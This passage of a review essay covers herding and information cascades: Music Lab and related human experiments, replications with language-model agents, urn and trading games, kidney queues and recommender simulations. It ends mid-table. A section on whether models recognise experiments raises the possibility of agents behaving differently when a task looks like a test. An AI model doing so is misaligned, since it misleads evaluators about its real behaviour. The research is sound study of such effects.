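Van de Rijt's view that the correction was close to complete fits the unranked worlds, but the ranked worlds had made up only about half of the shortfall when the experiment ended. Hashemi and colleagues also compared two predictors of a song's market share in the influence worlds. They used its intrinsic appeal, and they used its share among a world's first 30 visitors to predict its share among everyone after them. Appeal was the better predictor in the unranked worlds (a correlation of 0.74 against 0.32), while early share was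 better in the ranked worlds (0.72 against 0.56), although the first 30 visitors made only about 40 downloads among 48 songs. The overall order of the songs can move towards intrinsic appeal while a few early leaders keep much of their extra share.

One reason for the correction is that visitors heard a song before they downloaded it. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data and concluded that other people's choices affected which songs visitors tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. Each download therefore reflected the listener's own opinion, unlike a choice made in a cascade. A dull song at the top of the chart got more plays, but a smaller share of them led to downloads. Van de Rijt adds that the earliest visitors had no useful counts, so many of them missed the best songs. Later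 visitors mostly tried popular songs, which by then tended to be good ones, so in that case the counts helped the crowd to correct itself.

### When people can't choose the alternative

None of these experiments ran until popularity settled, so van de Rijt ran a longer one. It had 5,068 online participants and seven questions with two options each, on subjects from wallpaper to fictional election candidates. For each question, van de Rijt gave the less-liked option a false lead of about 93 percent to 7. The first 100 participants chose it about half the time, compared with an average of 37 percent among people who saw no counts. Later participants saw a smaller lead and copied it less, and the better-liked option ended up ahead on all seven questions.

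The result changed when popularity also determined what people could choose. In another version, the software picked two earlier choices at random for each newcomer. If they differed, the newcomer saw the counts and chose between the two options; otherwise, the software recorded the shared option automatically. When 93 percent of earlier choices were A, 86 percent of newcomers drew A twice and could not choose B.

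This rule makes lock-in much easier. Let x be A's share so far and c the probability that a newcomer with a real choice picks A. The next recorded choice is then A with probability

x² + 2x(1 − x)c

When everyone can choose freely, an option with a 93 percent share keeps that share only if at least 93 percent of newcomers choose it. Under the exposure rule, an option with share x keeps it if c, the fraction of newcomers with a choice who pick that option, is at least one half. On two of the seven questions, 54 and 55 percent of the participants with a choice picked the less-liked option, and it locked in. This version had only about 550 participants, and its rule was extreme because most of them had no alternative.

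Van de Rijt concludes that lasting errors in culture and markets come mainly from obstacles to trying less popular options, and seldom from an overwhelming urge to copy. This argument does not overturn the findings of Salganik and colleagues on inequality and the size of a hit, because popularity can greatly exaggerate small differences in appeal even when the songs end up in the right order. Songs of nearly equal appeal may still finish in a different order each time. A temporary false lead can also make money for whoever creates it.

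### One vote, four donations and two parties

In 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested how much a single early vote can influence later ones. On a website similar to the discussion site Reddit, where users vote comments up or down, they randomly gave more than 100,000 new comments one false upvote, one false downvote or neither. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reports that comments with a false upvote were more likely than untouched ones to receive further upvotes. Comments with a false downvote received more downvotes, but also enough extra upvotes to offset them, and ended up slightly but not significantly ahead of untouched comments.

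Larger early advantages bring diminishing returns. Van de Rijt and others gave random projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter zero, one or four donations. Projects given four later received about eight times as many donations from other people as projects given none, but only about twice as many as projects given one, a difference that was not statistically significant. These initial donations made no detectable difference to how many projects reached their funding goal.

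Early choices can have more influence in politics than in music. Macy and colleagues (2019) had supporters of different parties give their views on policy issues in parallel worlds. According to Hashemi and colleagues, the parties switched sides on issues from one world to another, depending on what the early participants happened to choose. Van de Rijt's condition suggests why this might happen more easily with policies than with songs. If people have only a weak opinion of their own on an issue, it does little to counter the influence of early choices, and people who want to agree with their party have a reason to follow it beyond anything they learn about the policy. However, later analyses of some experiments of this kind have found a tendency towards self-correction.

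### Popularity or position

A ranked list can affect people in two ways. They may take a high count as evidence that a song is good, or they may play whatever is at the top. The unranked version of Music Lab isolates the effect of the counts because each visitor saw the songs in a different random order. The counts alone raised the Gini coefficient by 0.15, about half the increase of 0.31 in the ranked version.

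The remaining half is harder to interpret. Hashemi and colleagues show that in the independent world of the ranked version, visitors still played songs near the top of the column far more often, even though the order was random and there were no counts. Some of the extra inequality therefore probably came from position. The two versions also had different layouts and different visitors, 36 percent of whom were female in the unranked version and 74 percent in the ranked one. The false-popularity experiment cannot separate the effects of position and counts either, because it changed both at once.

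Hashemi and colleagues suggest listing songs from least to most popular, with the counts shown. People who mainly notice the top of a list would then play the least popular songs, while people who learn from popularity would look further down. Showing the counts beside a column of songs in random order would also help separate these two effects, because it would keep the layout the same and remove the link between a song's count and its position.

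If a song's position in the list affects how much attention it gets, later visitors who trust the counts will overrate songs that were merely easy to find. A ranked list can still correct this, because neighbouring songs get almost equal attention and the better one can overtake the other. Correction is less likely for a song far down a long catalogue. In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues conclude from their own experiment that unpredictability is not inherent in social influence, so the design of the page may matter. Hiding the counts would stop visitors from learning from popularity, but a list still sorted by downloads would keep sending them to the songs at the top.

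## Experiments with populations of AI agents

The participants in Music Lab were people, but companies now also use large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to recommend products, grade written work and shop on customers' behalf, and one model often reads another's output. If a model treats a popularity count as evidence of quality, thousands of copies of it may follow the same early lead. Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025) reports a speech in which Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, raised a similar concern about finance, warning that generative AI could lead to herding and amplify market swings.

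In many conformity tests, researchers show a model a made-up majority answer and check whether the model changes its own. These tests can reveal that a model is easily swayed, but a cascade also requires each choice to change what the next agent sees.

### Music Lab with AI agents

Hashemi and colleagues created this loop by repeating Music Lab with 13 language models. They used a music generator to write 48 new songs, so that no model could have met the songs or their reputations in training, and gave the models only the titles and lyrics. Each of the 168,480 agents was a separate call to a model, with an invented age, gender, country and pair of favourite genres. The agents took turns:

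1. The agent saw all 48 titles and picked four.
2. It read the lyrics of those four and decided, for each one, whether to recommend the song.
3. The software added one to the count of each recommended song before the next agent's turn.

The experiment used 17 separate worlds for each model. One world of 1,440 agents hid the counts, to measure each song's intrinsic appeal to that model. Eight worlds of 720 agents showed the counts beside titles in random order, and eight more showed the counts and sorted the titles by them. Unlike in the theory of AI systems trained on people's beliefs, the models did not change during the experiment, so any feedback came only through the counts.

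The main measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, expresses how far the counts moved recommendations away from intrinsic appeal. For each song, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the song's share of recommendations in a world with counts (pᵢ) and its share in the world without them (qᵢ). It weights each logarithm by pᵢ and adds them up:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ × log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

D is zero if the counts change nothing. Suppose all 48 songs appeal equally to agents who see no counts. If the counts then led one song to take half of all recommendations and the others split the rest evenly, D would be 1.25 in natural logarithms. The 13 models averaged 1.19 with sorted lists, almost as large a shift. For people in the original Music Lab, D was about a quarter of the models' average, which in this example corresponds to one song taking a fifth of the total.

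### How the agents compared with people

With counts shown in random order, the agents diverged from their independent choices about nine times as far as people did. With sorted lists, the ratio fell to about four because sorting affected people more. Sorting raised the agents' divergence by about two thirds, while these ratios imply that it nearly quadrupled people's. Most of the models picked from all positions about equally, while people preferred the top of the list.

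Results varied widely between models. Five of the 13 were reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. The other eight diverged 2.4 times as far as these five with random order and 3.2 times as far with sorted lists. GPT-5 came close to the human level with sorted lists, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far as people.

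| | People | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of popularity with intrinsic appeal, random order | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| The same, sorted lists | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Correlation of later popularity with the first 30 agents' choices, random order | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| The same, sorted lists | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Rise in the Gini coefficient caused by counts, random order | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
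| The same, sorted lists | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

By some of these measures, the reasoning models herded no more than people. Song popularity tracked intrinsic appeal at least as closely among these models as among people, and the counts increased inequality less. But their choices were already much more concentrated than people's before any counts appeared. The weaker models did worse on every measure. In Gemma 3 4B's sorted worlds, the first 30 agents' choices correlated with all later choices at 0.998, while intrinsic appeal correlated with them at only 0.12.

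The first 30 agents' strong influence is partly due to sample size. Thirty agents could make up to 120 recommendations, about three times the number of downloads made by the first 30 visitors to a Music Lab world. A larger early sample better predicts what later agents would have liked anyway. Sample size cannot explain the result for Gemma 3 4B, because its final ranking was only weakly related to intrinsic appeal.

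Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models herded less. They compared divergence with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, general problem-solving and multi-step tasks. The rank correlation was −0.85 with sorted lists and −0.55 with random order, the latter borderline significant. The reasoning models averaged 32 on the index and the others 11, so the study cannot separate the effect of step-by-step reasoning from that of general ability.

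Unlike people's rankings in Music Lab, the agents' rankings did not consistently move back towards the songs' intrinsic appeal. The direction of change varied across models and worlds, and the average change was close to zero with sorted lists. GPT-5 had little to correct, because the popularity of its songs already had a correlation of 0.89 with its independent choices when songs were listed in random order. In the weakest models, wrong rankings persisted, though some might have corrected themselves after more than 720 agents.

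When each agent could pick 12 songs to read instead of four, the average divergence with sorted lists fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell for all 13 models. This fits van de Rijt's view that lasting errors come mostly from obstacles to trying less popular options. Making the models' output less random did not reduce divergence, which rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75, among the eight models without step-by-step reasoning.

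### Limits of the comparison

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a rough benchmark because people and agents did different tasks. People heard the songs and sampled as many as they liked, while agents read lyrics, always sampled four and gave up nothing by recommending a song. Researchers would need to give people the agents' version of the task to measure how much of the gap comes from the models.

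Each world also contained copies of a single model. Invented personal details add some variety, but a marketplace where shoppers use models from several companies might behave differently, since the models' different preferences would counteract each other. The agents had no reward for being right, and no song was objectively the right choice. An early lead may influence agents' choices more or less when a wrong recommendation has consequences.

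The levels of herding also reflect only the models tested. The most capable of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 48 on the index, and developers have since released stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6. If the trend across the 13 models continues, newer models should herd less on simple tasks like this one. But operators may keep using small, cheap models, which herded most, for bulk jobs such as ranking products.

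Studies of shopping and rating suggest that the effect extends beyond songs. Hashemi and colleagues cite experiments in which popularity cues influenced which products models recommended and how they scored answers when judging them. In another experiment, 100 agents rated a film one after another while seeing the average of the earlier ratings, and their ratings stayed close to it.

### Whether the models recognise the experiment

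Language models learn from text that includes much of social science, so a model may recognise a famous experiment from its instructions and produce the textbook result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 simulations of social behaviour from 350 papers. The name stands for six requirements: agents should have varied profiles, truly interact and have memory; their instructions should exert minimal control and leave them unaware of what the experiment is about; and researchers should check the results against real human data.

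The auditors gave the studies' instructions to six recent models and asked what each experiment was about. The models identified it 65 percent of the time. A study passed the test of unawareness if fewer than half of the six models guessed its purpose. Only 16 percent of the studies of conformity and peer influence that the auditors could assess passed. About half of the instructions appeared to steer agents towards the expected result. In one study of fake news, the instructions told agents to favour information that fitted their existing beliefs. When the auditors removed that line, the share of agents who ended up believing the news fell from 56 to 33 percent.

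They also repeated an experiment on herding. In the original, a model answered a multiple-choice question, read how many other agents had chosen each option, and could then change its answer. In the new version, the model instead had a short conversation with agents that the researchers had told to favour another answer, and had to work out what the others thought. Over 2,152 questions put to GPT-4o mini, the odds of switching to the other answer were about 1.5 times as high after reading the numbers as after a conversation. For example, if the model changed half of its answers after reading the numbers, it would change about 39 percent after a conversation. Herding was therefore weaker in the new version, and in some configurations it vanished.

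The drop is hard to interpret because the new version changed two things at once. It made the experiment harder to recognise, and it replaced a precise count with a few remarks, which are weaker evidence of how many others disagree. In a different experiment, on friendships and enmities among three agents, the auditors varied the conditions separately. Conversation alone made almost no difference, while hiding the purpose lowered the rate of the expected result by 26 percentage points. This suggests that recognition can matter a great deal, at least for a theory as well known as the one tested there.

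The song experiment meets most of the audit's requirements. The counts come from earlier agents' choices, not from the researchers, which qualifies as indirect interaction under the audit. The researchers do not instruct agents to value popularity, and they compare the results with human data. Each agent acts only once and so has no memory, but Music Lab's visitors also acted only once. The main weakness is that agents may recognize the experiment, because 48 unknown songs with a running count closely resemble the famous Music Lab study.

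Two points weaken this objection. First, the audit found that newer models recognise experiments more often, yet in the song experiment the more capable models herded less. If agents were acting out a result they had read about, one would expect the more capable models to herd more, although a capable model might also recognise the trap and avoid it. Second, the audit concerns claims about human society and expressly excludes studies of how groups of AI agents behave. A shopping agent on a real website will also read a plain number of sales or stars, so a test that shows such numbers is closer to its working conditions than a round-table conversation is.

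Hashemi and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about AI agents than about people. They would be weaker evidence even about AI agents if the models behaved differently when a task looked like a test. Putting the counts in the middle of an ordinary shopping task would help show whether they do.

### Language models in the classic games

Unlike song choices, which have no correct answer, the urn game can show whether a model gives the crowd too much weight, because the researcher knows how strong each piece of evidence is. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models on a version that presented the two urns as two diagnoses, two verdicts or two types of investment. In each trial, a model received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, along with the accuracy of each. A weight of 1 in the table means the models used the evidence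 as Bayes' rule requires.

| Task | Stated accuracy of clue and advisers | Weight on own clue | Weight on each adviser | Followed own clue when the evidence was balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court case | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |
| Diagnosis | 67% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

People lean much more towards their own evidence, which they followed in 85 percent of such ties in the experiments of Goeree and colleagues. The models were closer to indifferent, and they sided with the advisers when the evidence was weak. Describing the advisers as humans or as AI systems in the instructions made no difference.

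The paper interprets the high weight in the court case as something like social pressure, which takes over when evidence is poor. A simpler possible explanation is that the models adjusted too little to the stated accuracy, which would make them overrate weak advisers and underrate good ones even with no tendency to conform. The weights imply that the models treated advisers as 58, 61 and 65 percent accurate when the instructions gave 55, 67 and 70. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because each level of accuracy was paired with a different story. The researchers also scripted the advisers' decisions, so no model's answer affected the next one.

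In a trading game, by contrast, models almost ignored other traders' choices. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had four models play a game that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had earlier run with 32 financial professionals. A share starts at a price of 50 and turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Traders receive a private signal that is 70 percent accurate, see the earlier trades, and say whether they would buy, sell or do nothing after each possible signal. A simulated dealer adjusts the price after every trade.

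In the first version, everyone knows that there is news about the share, so each trader should follow her signal, as in Avery and Zemsky's simplest market. On average, the models did so in 61 percent of decisions, compared with 46 percent for the professionals. Individual models ranged from 37 percent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 98 percent (Llama 3), so the average is a poor predictor of any one model's behavior.

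The second version makes herding profitable. There is only a 15 percent chance of news, and only traders with a signal know when it has arrived. The dealer therefore assumes that most trades are uninformed and moves the price too little. A trader who has a bad signal but sees a run of purchases may do best to buy.

| | Professionals | AI agents | AI agents with guidance on maximising profit |
|---|---|---|---|
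| Followed their signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Traded with the crowd whatever their signal | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Situations in which herding was the most profitable choice | 40% | 37% | 82% |

The models missed profitable trades. In one case, the earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only the signal's accuracy and valued the share at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. Given the earlier trades, the share was worth 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so the model should have bought in either case. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to make the most profitable decision, the agents herded in nearly half of all decisions, and none of this herding was against their own interest.

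Small changes in presentation also affected the agents' decisions. When a green signal meant good news and a red one bad news, the agents followed their signals 99 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, this fell to 51 percent, and a quarter of the decisions were plain errors, such as selling on good news.

Hansen and Lee suggest that advice from AI could lead to fewer price bubbles caused by herding. The song experiment suggests the opposite, probably because its agents had a different kind of private information. Trading agents had a signal with a stated accuracy, which they could turn into a value in one step, while using the crowd's information took further reasoning. Agents choosing among 48 song titles knew almost nothing about the songs except the counts. Whether a model herds may therefore depend more on which information is easiest to use than on a general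 tendency to conform.

Bubbles can also form without herding in this sense. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI agents trading with one another expected recent price movements to continue and acted on those expectations, as many human investors do. Agents that trade this way need not ignore any private signal. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes from its own simulated markets that it is hard to know in advance whether a bubble will arise. Hansen and Lee also mention regulators' separate worry that many firms may rely on the same model, which would make their trades alike even if no firm could see what the others did.

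### A theorem about agents that follow Bayes' rule

*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives a result that does not depend on how a particular model behaves. It studies a line of agents that each combine a language model with a small program that applies Bayes' rule. The language model reads a private text and assigns it one of a few labels, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". The program combines the label with the social belief and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Later agents see the action but not the label or the text.

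Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that such a line is certain to enter an information cascade after a finite number of agents. The signals are bounded because there are only a few possible labels, so the logic of the basic model applies. Letting a fixed number of the next agents see each label delays the cascade but does not prevent it.

In one example, a sequence of agents examines a user's posts to judge whether the user spreads hate speech. The language model, Mixtral-8x7B, labels posts correctly 80 percent of the time. In one run, the agents start with a 34 percent belief in the wrong verdict and still end up in a cascade on it. These figures imply that this should happen about 5 percent of the time. If the first label is correct, belief in the wrong verdict falls to 11 percent, and every later agent copies the right verdict. A cascade on the wrong verdict needs two wrong labels in a row,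 either at the start or after earlier labels have cancelled out. A single agent that read one post would be wrong 20 percent of the time, so the sequence does better. But its error rate stays at about 5 percent however many posts there are, whereas agents that could see all the labels would come ever closer to certainty.

The theorem applies to the program that does the arithmetic, and has little bearing on a language model that only reads a popularity count and answers. It assumes that every agent knows how accurate the labels are, that the truth does not change, and that there are few options and labels. The agents in the song experiment met none of the conditions on how agents calculate, and the nine models in the urn game weighted evidence differently from Bayes' rule.

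The theorem covers an ordinary case that involves only one agent. The agent works through a long file in pieces and keeps only its verdict on each one, because storing the text would be too expensive or would breach someone's privacy. Each new verdict then depends on earlier verdicts whose evidence is gone, and the agent can end up copying its own earlier verdicts.

Jain and Krishnamurthy propose that agents share their labels until the social belief passes a threshold, and only then rely on earlier actions. They prove that such a threshold rule is the best policy under certain conditions on costs and accuracy. An operator can also start with a larger, more accurate model and switch to a cheaper one later. With 90 percent accurate labels, for example, copying starts only when the social belief reaches 90 percent, compared with 80 percent in the hate-speech example.

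## Evidence from recommender simulations and deployed platforms

In the urn game and Music Lab, researchers could tell what people would have chosen on their own. A deployed platform usually has only a log of choices. If most of its users pick the same product, they may have copied one another, but they may also share a taste, recognise a good product or choose whatever is at the top of the page.

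Herding, in the economists' sense, wastes private information because people ignore what they know or give it too little weight. Even a sharp rise in concentration, where a few options attract most of the choices, does not establish herding. If Banerjee's hundred diners could read one another's signals, they would all eat at B, and no information would be wasted. Information can also be wasted with little concentration, for example if half the towns in a country are in a cascade on one surgical practice and half on another.

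### Refused kidneys

The kidney queue is closer to the urn game than most real settings are, because a patient who receives an offer knows what everyone ahead decided. Zhang studied 9,384 decisions by 338 patients about 275 kidneys in one large Texas transplant region. Patients accepted 2.9 percent of offers, and the average kidney went to the 34th person in its queue.

In 58 cases both kidneys came from the same donor, so they had the same clinical measurements and were offered to the same pool of patients. On average, the kidney accepted earlier went to the 30th patient and the other to the 45th. Zhang treats this gap as first evidence that refusals make later patients more likely to refuse. By itself the evidence is weak, because sorting each pair into an earlier and a later kidney guarantees a gap. If every patient accepted with probability 2.9 percent and ignored everyone else's decisions,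 the two kidneys would end up 34 places apart on average.

In a regression that adjusted for the recorded characteristics of patient and kidney, each earlier refusal was associated with about 1.4 percent lower odds of acceptance, so thirty refusals corresponded to odds about a third lower. But every doctor may have seen a flaw that the records omit, in which case kidneys with many refusals were of worse quality.

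Zhang therefore fitted two models to the same decisions. In one, all patients know something about the kidney that the researcher cannot see, which lowers its appeal equally at every place in the queue. In the other, each patient has a private signal and also learns from the refusals ahead of her, so doubts grow along the queue at a rate that depends on who refused. A refusal is strong evidence against the kidney if it comes from a patient with a perfect tissue match, but weak evidence if it comes from one who can wait for something better. The learning model fitted significantly better. The same patient stands at different places in different queues, which helps to distinguish the models, but the comparison assumes that both quality and signals are normally distributed.

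The study also controls for time on ice, but patients were more likely to accept kidneys that had spent longer on ice. Zhang suggests this is because they rejected bad organs at once and took longer to evaluate borderline ones. If so, time on ice is a poor measure of deterioration, and the estimated effect of earlier refusals may partly reflect deterioration.

Zhang used the fitted model to simulate 10,000 kidneys and compared each decision with the one a patient would make if she knew the kidney's true quality.

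| What patients can use | Right decisions | Wrong refusals | Wrong acceptances | Total patient welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own signal only | 88.2% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 64.9 |
| Own signal and earlier refusals | 89.1% | 10.1% | 0.8% | 88.6 |
| Own signal and the signals of everyone ahead | 97.3% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 102.2 |

With full knowledge, welfare would be 102.6. Patients therefore gain from watching others, as people do in the basic model, but they refuse many kidneys that they should accept. This is mild herding rather than a cascade, because private signals still affect decisions all the way down the queue in the fitted model. The sample may understate the problem because it contains only kidneys that somebody accepted, while patients nationwide refused more than 10 percent of deceased donors' kidneys until they had to be discarded.

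Employers similarly rely on earlier decisions when they read a gap in a CV as a sign that others have turned the applicant down. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite field experiments in which this inference made it harder for people to find work the longer they had been unemployed.

### Software downloads

Download sites publish how popular each program is. *Analysis of Herding on the Internet* (Duan, Gu and Whinston, 2005) is a pilot study that uses daily data from CNET Download.com, a library of over 30,000 free or free-to-try programs. Nobody paid for a download, so price could not explain differences in popularity. The first results cover 24 days in January 2005 and include 1,535 daily observations of programs that remove spyware.

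They related each program's share of the day's downloads to its total downloads so far, its user rating, the time since its listing and the number of competitors. They also included a fixed effect for each program, a constant that absorbs anything about the program that did not change during the period, including its basic quality. An extra million past downloads went with about 4.5 percentage points more of the day's downloads. The link weakened as a program aged, at a rate that implies it would vanish after about 650 days. User ratings made no detectable difference.

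A fixed effect does not control for factors that change over time. If a magazine praised a program in mid-January, the program's total and daily share would both rise over the following days, even if no visitor looked at the count.

*Informational cascades and software adoption on the Internet* (Duan, Gu and Whinston, 2009) found distinct jumps and drops in downloads when a program's place in the download ranking changed. A program's quality seldom changes in step with its rank, so the jumps suggest that people respond to the ranking itself. User reviews had no effect on downloads of the most popular program and an increasingly positive effect further down the ranking. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for network effects, word of mouth and the normal spread of a new product.

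One would expect this pattern if people who chose the top program were in a cascade and people who chose other programs were still weighing the evidence, but it has other explanations. A higher-ranked program usually gets a better position on the page. Reviews are also public, so a person who ignores them is not necessarily ignoring private information, and one more good review may add little to what people already think of a famous program.

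What people do after downloading an app could also help reveal herding. If users set aside their own doubts to follow the crowd, more of them should later regret it. Zhao, Tian and Xue (2020) re-examine herding in *Herding and Software Adoption* with data on people who stopped using an app after adopting it. They note that cascades are hard to identify because researchers cannot observe users' private information. Abandonment is at best indirect evidence of that information, since a popular app might also attract curious people who never intended to keep it.

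### How a simulation of the loop works

Platforms rarely share their data, and nobody can rerun a real market without its recommender, so researchers simulate the feedback loop between users and algorithm. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) called the mixture of preference and influence that the loop leaves in the data "algorithmic confounding", and reported that it makes users' choices more alike and less valuable to them. Mansoury and co-authors (2020) studied how the loop amplifies bias, including popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to favour items that are already popular. According to Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, small initial biases in these early models grow into large imbalances as users and algorithm adapt to each other.

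Their own simulation adds regular retraining and starts from the real purchases of Amazon customers in the United States who volunteered their records. It works as follows:

1. The researchers train a recommender on the first months of real purchases.
2. On each simulated day, the customers who really bought something that day buy the same number of items.
3. For each item, a customer uses the recommender with probability η, the adoption rate. She picks one of the 20 items it recommends, and items with higher scores are more likely.
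4. Otherwise she chooses unaided from a list of items. Of these, 40 percent are popular with everyone, 40 percent are things she has often bought before and 20 percent are new to her.
5. At the end of each month, the researchers add the simulated purchases to the data and retrain the recommender.

They ran this for 24 simulated months with 2,191 customers, using several kinds of recommender and adoption rates from 0 to 1.

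### Individual and collective variety

Recommendations can increase the variety of products each person buys while reducing the variety bought overall. Suppose ten customers each buy a different product, and a recommender then persuades them all to buy the same three instead. Each customer now buys three products rather than one, but the shop sells only three different products rather than ten.

In the 2025 simulation, Barlacchi and colleagues found this pattern for most recommenders. They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, so a lower figure means more variety. The table compares full adoption with no adoption for the two recommenders that differed most.

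| | LightGCN | NeuMF |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of each customer's purchases | down 11% | down 35% |
| Gini coefficient of all sales together | up 28% | about the same |
| Overlap between customers' purchases | up 110% | down 33% |

LightGCN ended up recommending only the 20 best-selling items, so sales of everything else stopped growing. NeuMF, which had predicted real purchases most accurately, boosted items across the whole range. Under NeuMF, niche items sold more to customers who already bought them but gained hardly any new buyers. Customers who bought little barely changed their habits under either recommender.

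The loss of collective variety therefore depends on the algorithm, and also on the market. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, repeated the exercise with 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient on Amazon rose from 0.71 at no adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. As adoption went from 20 to 80 percent, coffee sales rose 36 percent, while some less popular items lost most of their sales. On Last.fm, which has far more items per user, the collective changes were small. The overlap between users' choices more than doubled on Amazon with three of the eight recommenders, but rose by at most 15 percent on Last.fm.

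Whether recommendations make an individual's choices more diverse depends on how diversity is measured. The individual Gini coefficient counts only items the person has bought at least once, so it measures how evenly she spreads her purchases, not how many different things she buys. A customer who buys coffee ten times and tea ten times scores 0, the best possible score. A customer who buys coffee ten times and ten other products once each scores 0.41, even though she buys eleven products instead of two. On Last.fm, SpectralCF improved the individual score mainly because people spread their listening more evenly over music they already played.

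The 2026 paper also tracked the individual Gini coefficient month by month. The coefficient rose steadily at every adoption rate, and Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual variety is illusory. But it would rise even for a customer whose habits never changed. If she always buys coffee half the time and each of ten other products one time in twenty, her coefficient is 0 after two purchases, whatever she bought, and settles near 0.41 as purchases accumulate.

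The rise also followed much the same course at every adoption rate in the study, including zero. If variety falls even when nobody follows a recommendation, the recommender cannot be the main cause. Comparing adoption rates isolates its effect. By that comparison, recommendations spread individual consumption more evenly, strongly on Last.fm and only slightly, if at all, on Amazon. The collective results are more reliable, because that measure includes every item in the catalogue, and concentration on Amazon rose more steeply when more people followed the recommendations.

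Some of the sameness may also come from how the researchers grouped products. The "items" in the 2025 study are 1,561 product categories, such as vitamins, so two customers who both buy vitamins count as alike even if they choose different brands.

### What the simulated customers lack

In both simulations, a customer who chooses unaided picks item i from her list with probability

exp(Vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ/τ)

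where τ sets how random her choices are and V is the value of an item to her:

Vᵢ = c + G × log(1 + sᵢ) + λ/(1 + sᵢ) + noise

Here sᵢ is the item's total sales so far, G depends on how unevenly the customer spreads her purchases, and λ is a bonus for rare items. The term c is the customer's average number of purchases, which is the same for every item, so it cancels out.

The formula has no term for how good an item is or how well it suits the customer. Her past purchases help determine what is on her list, but after that her choice depends on popularity, rarity and chance. Simulated customers therefore have no private signals that herding could lead them to ignore, and no recommendation can disappoint them. They also favour popular items even without a recommender. These simulations can show demand becoming concentrated and customers becoming more alike, but not herding in the economists'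 sense or whether anyone is worse off.

The simulation also fixes the adoption rate, so a simulated customer follows LightGCN's list of 20 bestsellers as readily as NeuMF's more varied and more accurate one. Real customers would probably learn to ignore a list that never changed. The 2025 paper lists price, brand loyalty and the wish for novelty as other factors it omits. It also leaves open how often the operator should retrain the recommender, which Acemoglu and colleagues found to be decisive in their model of an AI trained on people's beliefs.

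Schmit and Riquelme (2018), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, give users private tastes. Each user adds her own taste for each item to the platform's score, picks the item with the highest total and leaves an honest rating. The platform averages the ratings but has no data on the tastes that influenced the choices.

Suppose a stay at hotel X is worth 3.6 points to a guest with no special liking for it, and a stay at Y is worth 3.4. Half of all guests get an extra point from X and, independently, half get an extra point from Y. As long as X has the higher average rating, everyone goes there except guests who get the extra point only from Y. Two thirds of X's guests then get the extra point, so its average is 4.27. All of Y's guests get the extra point, so its average is 4.4, and Y overtakes the better hotel. In the long run the two averages meet, and about 7 guests in 100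 go to Y when X would have suited them better.

Collecting more ratings does not solve this problem, because the new ratings are biased in the same way. Standard bandit algorithms that score items by average ratings do not solve it either. Schmit and Riquelme suggest asking guests how the stay compared with what they expected, which would remove the effect of taste if guests answered accurately. With unbiased ratings, differences in taste lead people to try every hotel, so the platform has little need to arrange trials.

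This model is closer to an information cascade than the sales-based simulations are, because a platform that records only choices and ratings loses some of what each user knew. But every user in the model still acts on her own taste, and the information is lost when the platform averages the ratings.

### Experiments on working platforms

Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar ran an experiment on an online retail site in which real customers were randomly assigned different recommendations. They tested collaborative filtering, which recommends items chosen by other customers with similar histories. In a 2025 paper, Barlacchi and colleagues report that it increased the variety of individual purchases but reduced the variety of sales overall, as did most of the recommenders they simulated. They also cite a field experiment on Spotify by David Holtz and co-authors as evidence that recommendations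 make individual listening less diverse.

The two experiments may have produced different results because the businesses differ. A shop can sell a customer something from a department she has never visited, while a music service can keep a listener happy with more of what she already likes. Both experiments measured the spread of choices, and neither an increase nor a decrease in that spread shows whether people ignored something they knew.

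*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) follows the feedback loop further, from a change in what users saw to a change in what the algorithm later recommended. The experiment took place on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform ran a campaign to discourage late-night viewing, using short clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep.

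The platform randomly assigned 10 percent of its users to the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., its software added a fixed bonus to the score of the reminder clips for these users, which made a clip more likely to reach the feed. The bonus ended once a user had received one clip. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others and followed both groups for eight more weeks.

| Difference between treated and untreated users | Campaign week | Afterwards |
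|---|---|---|
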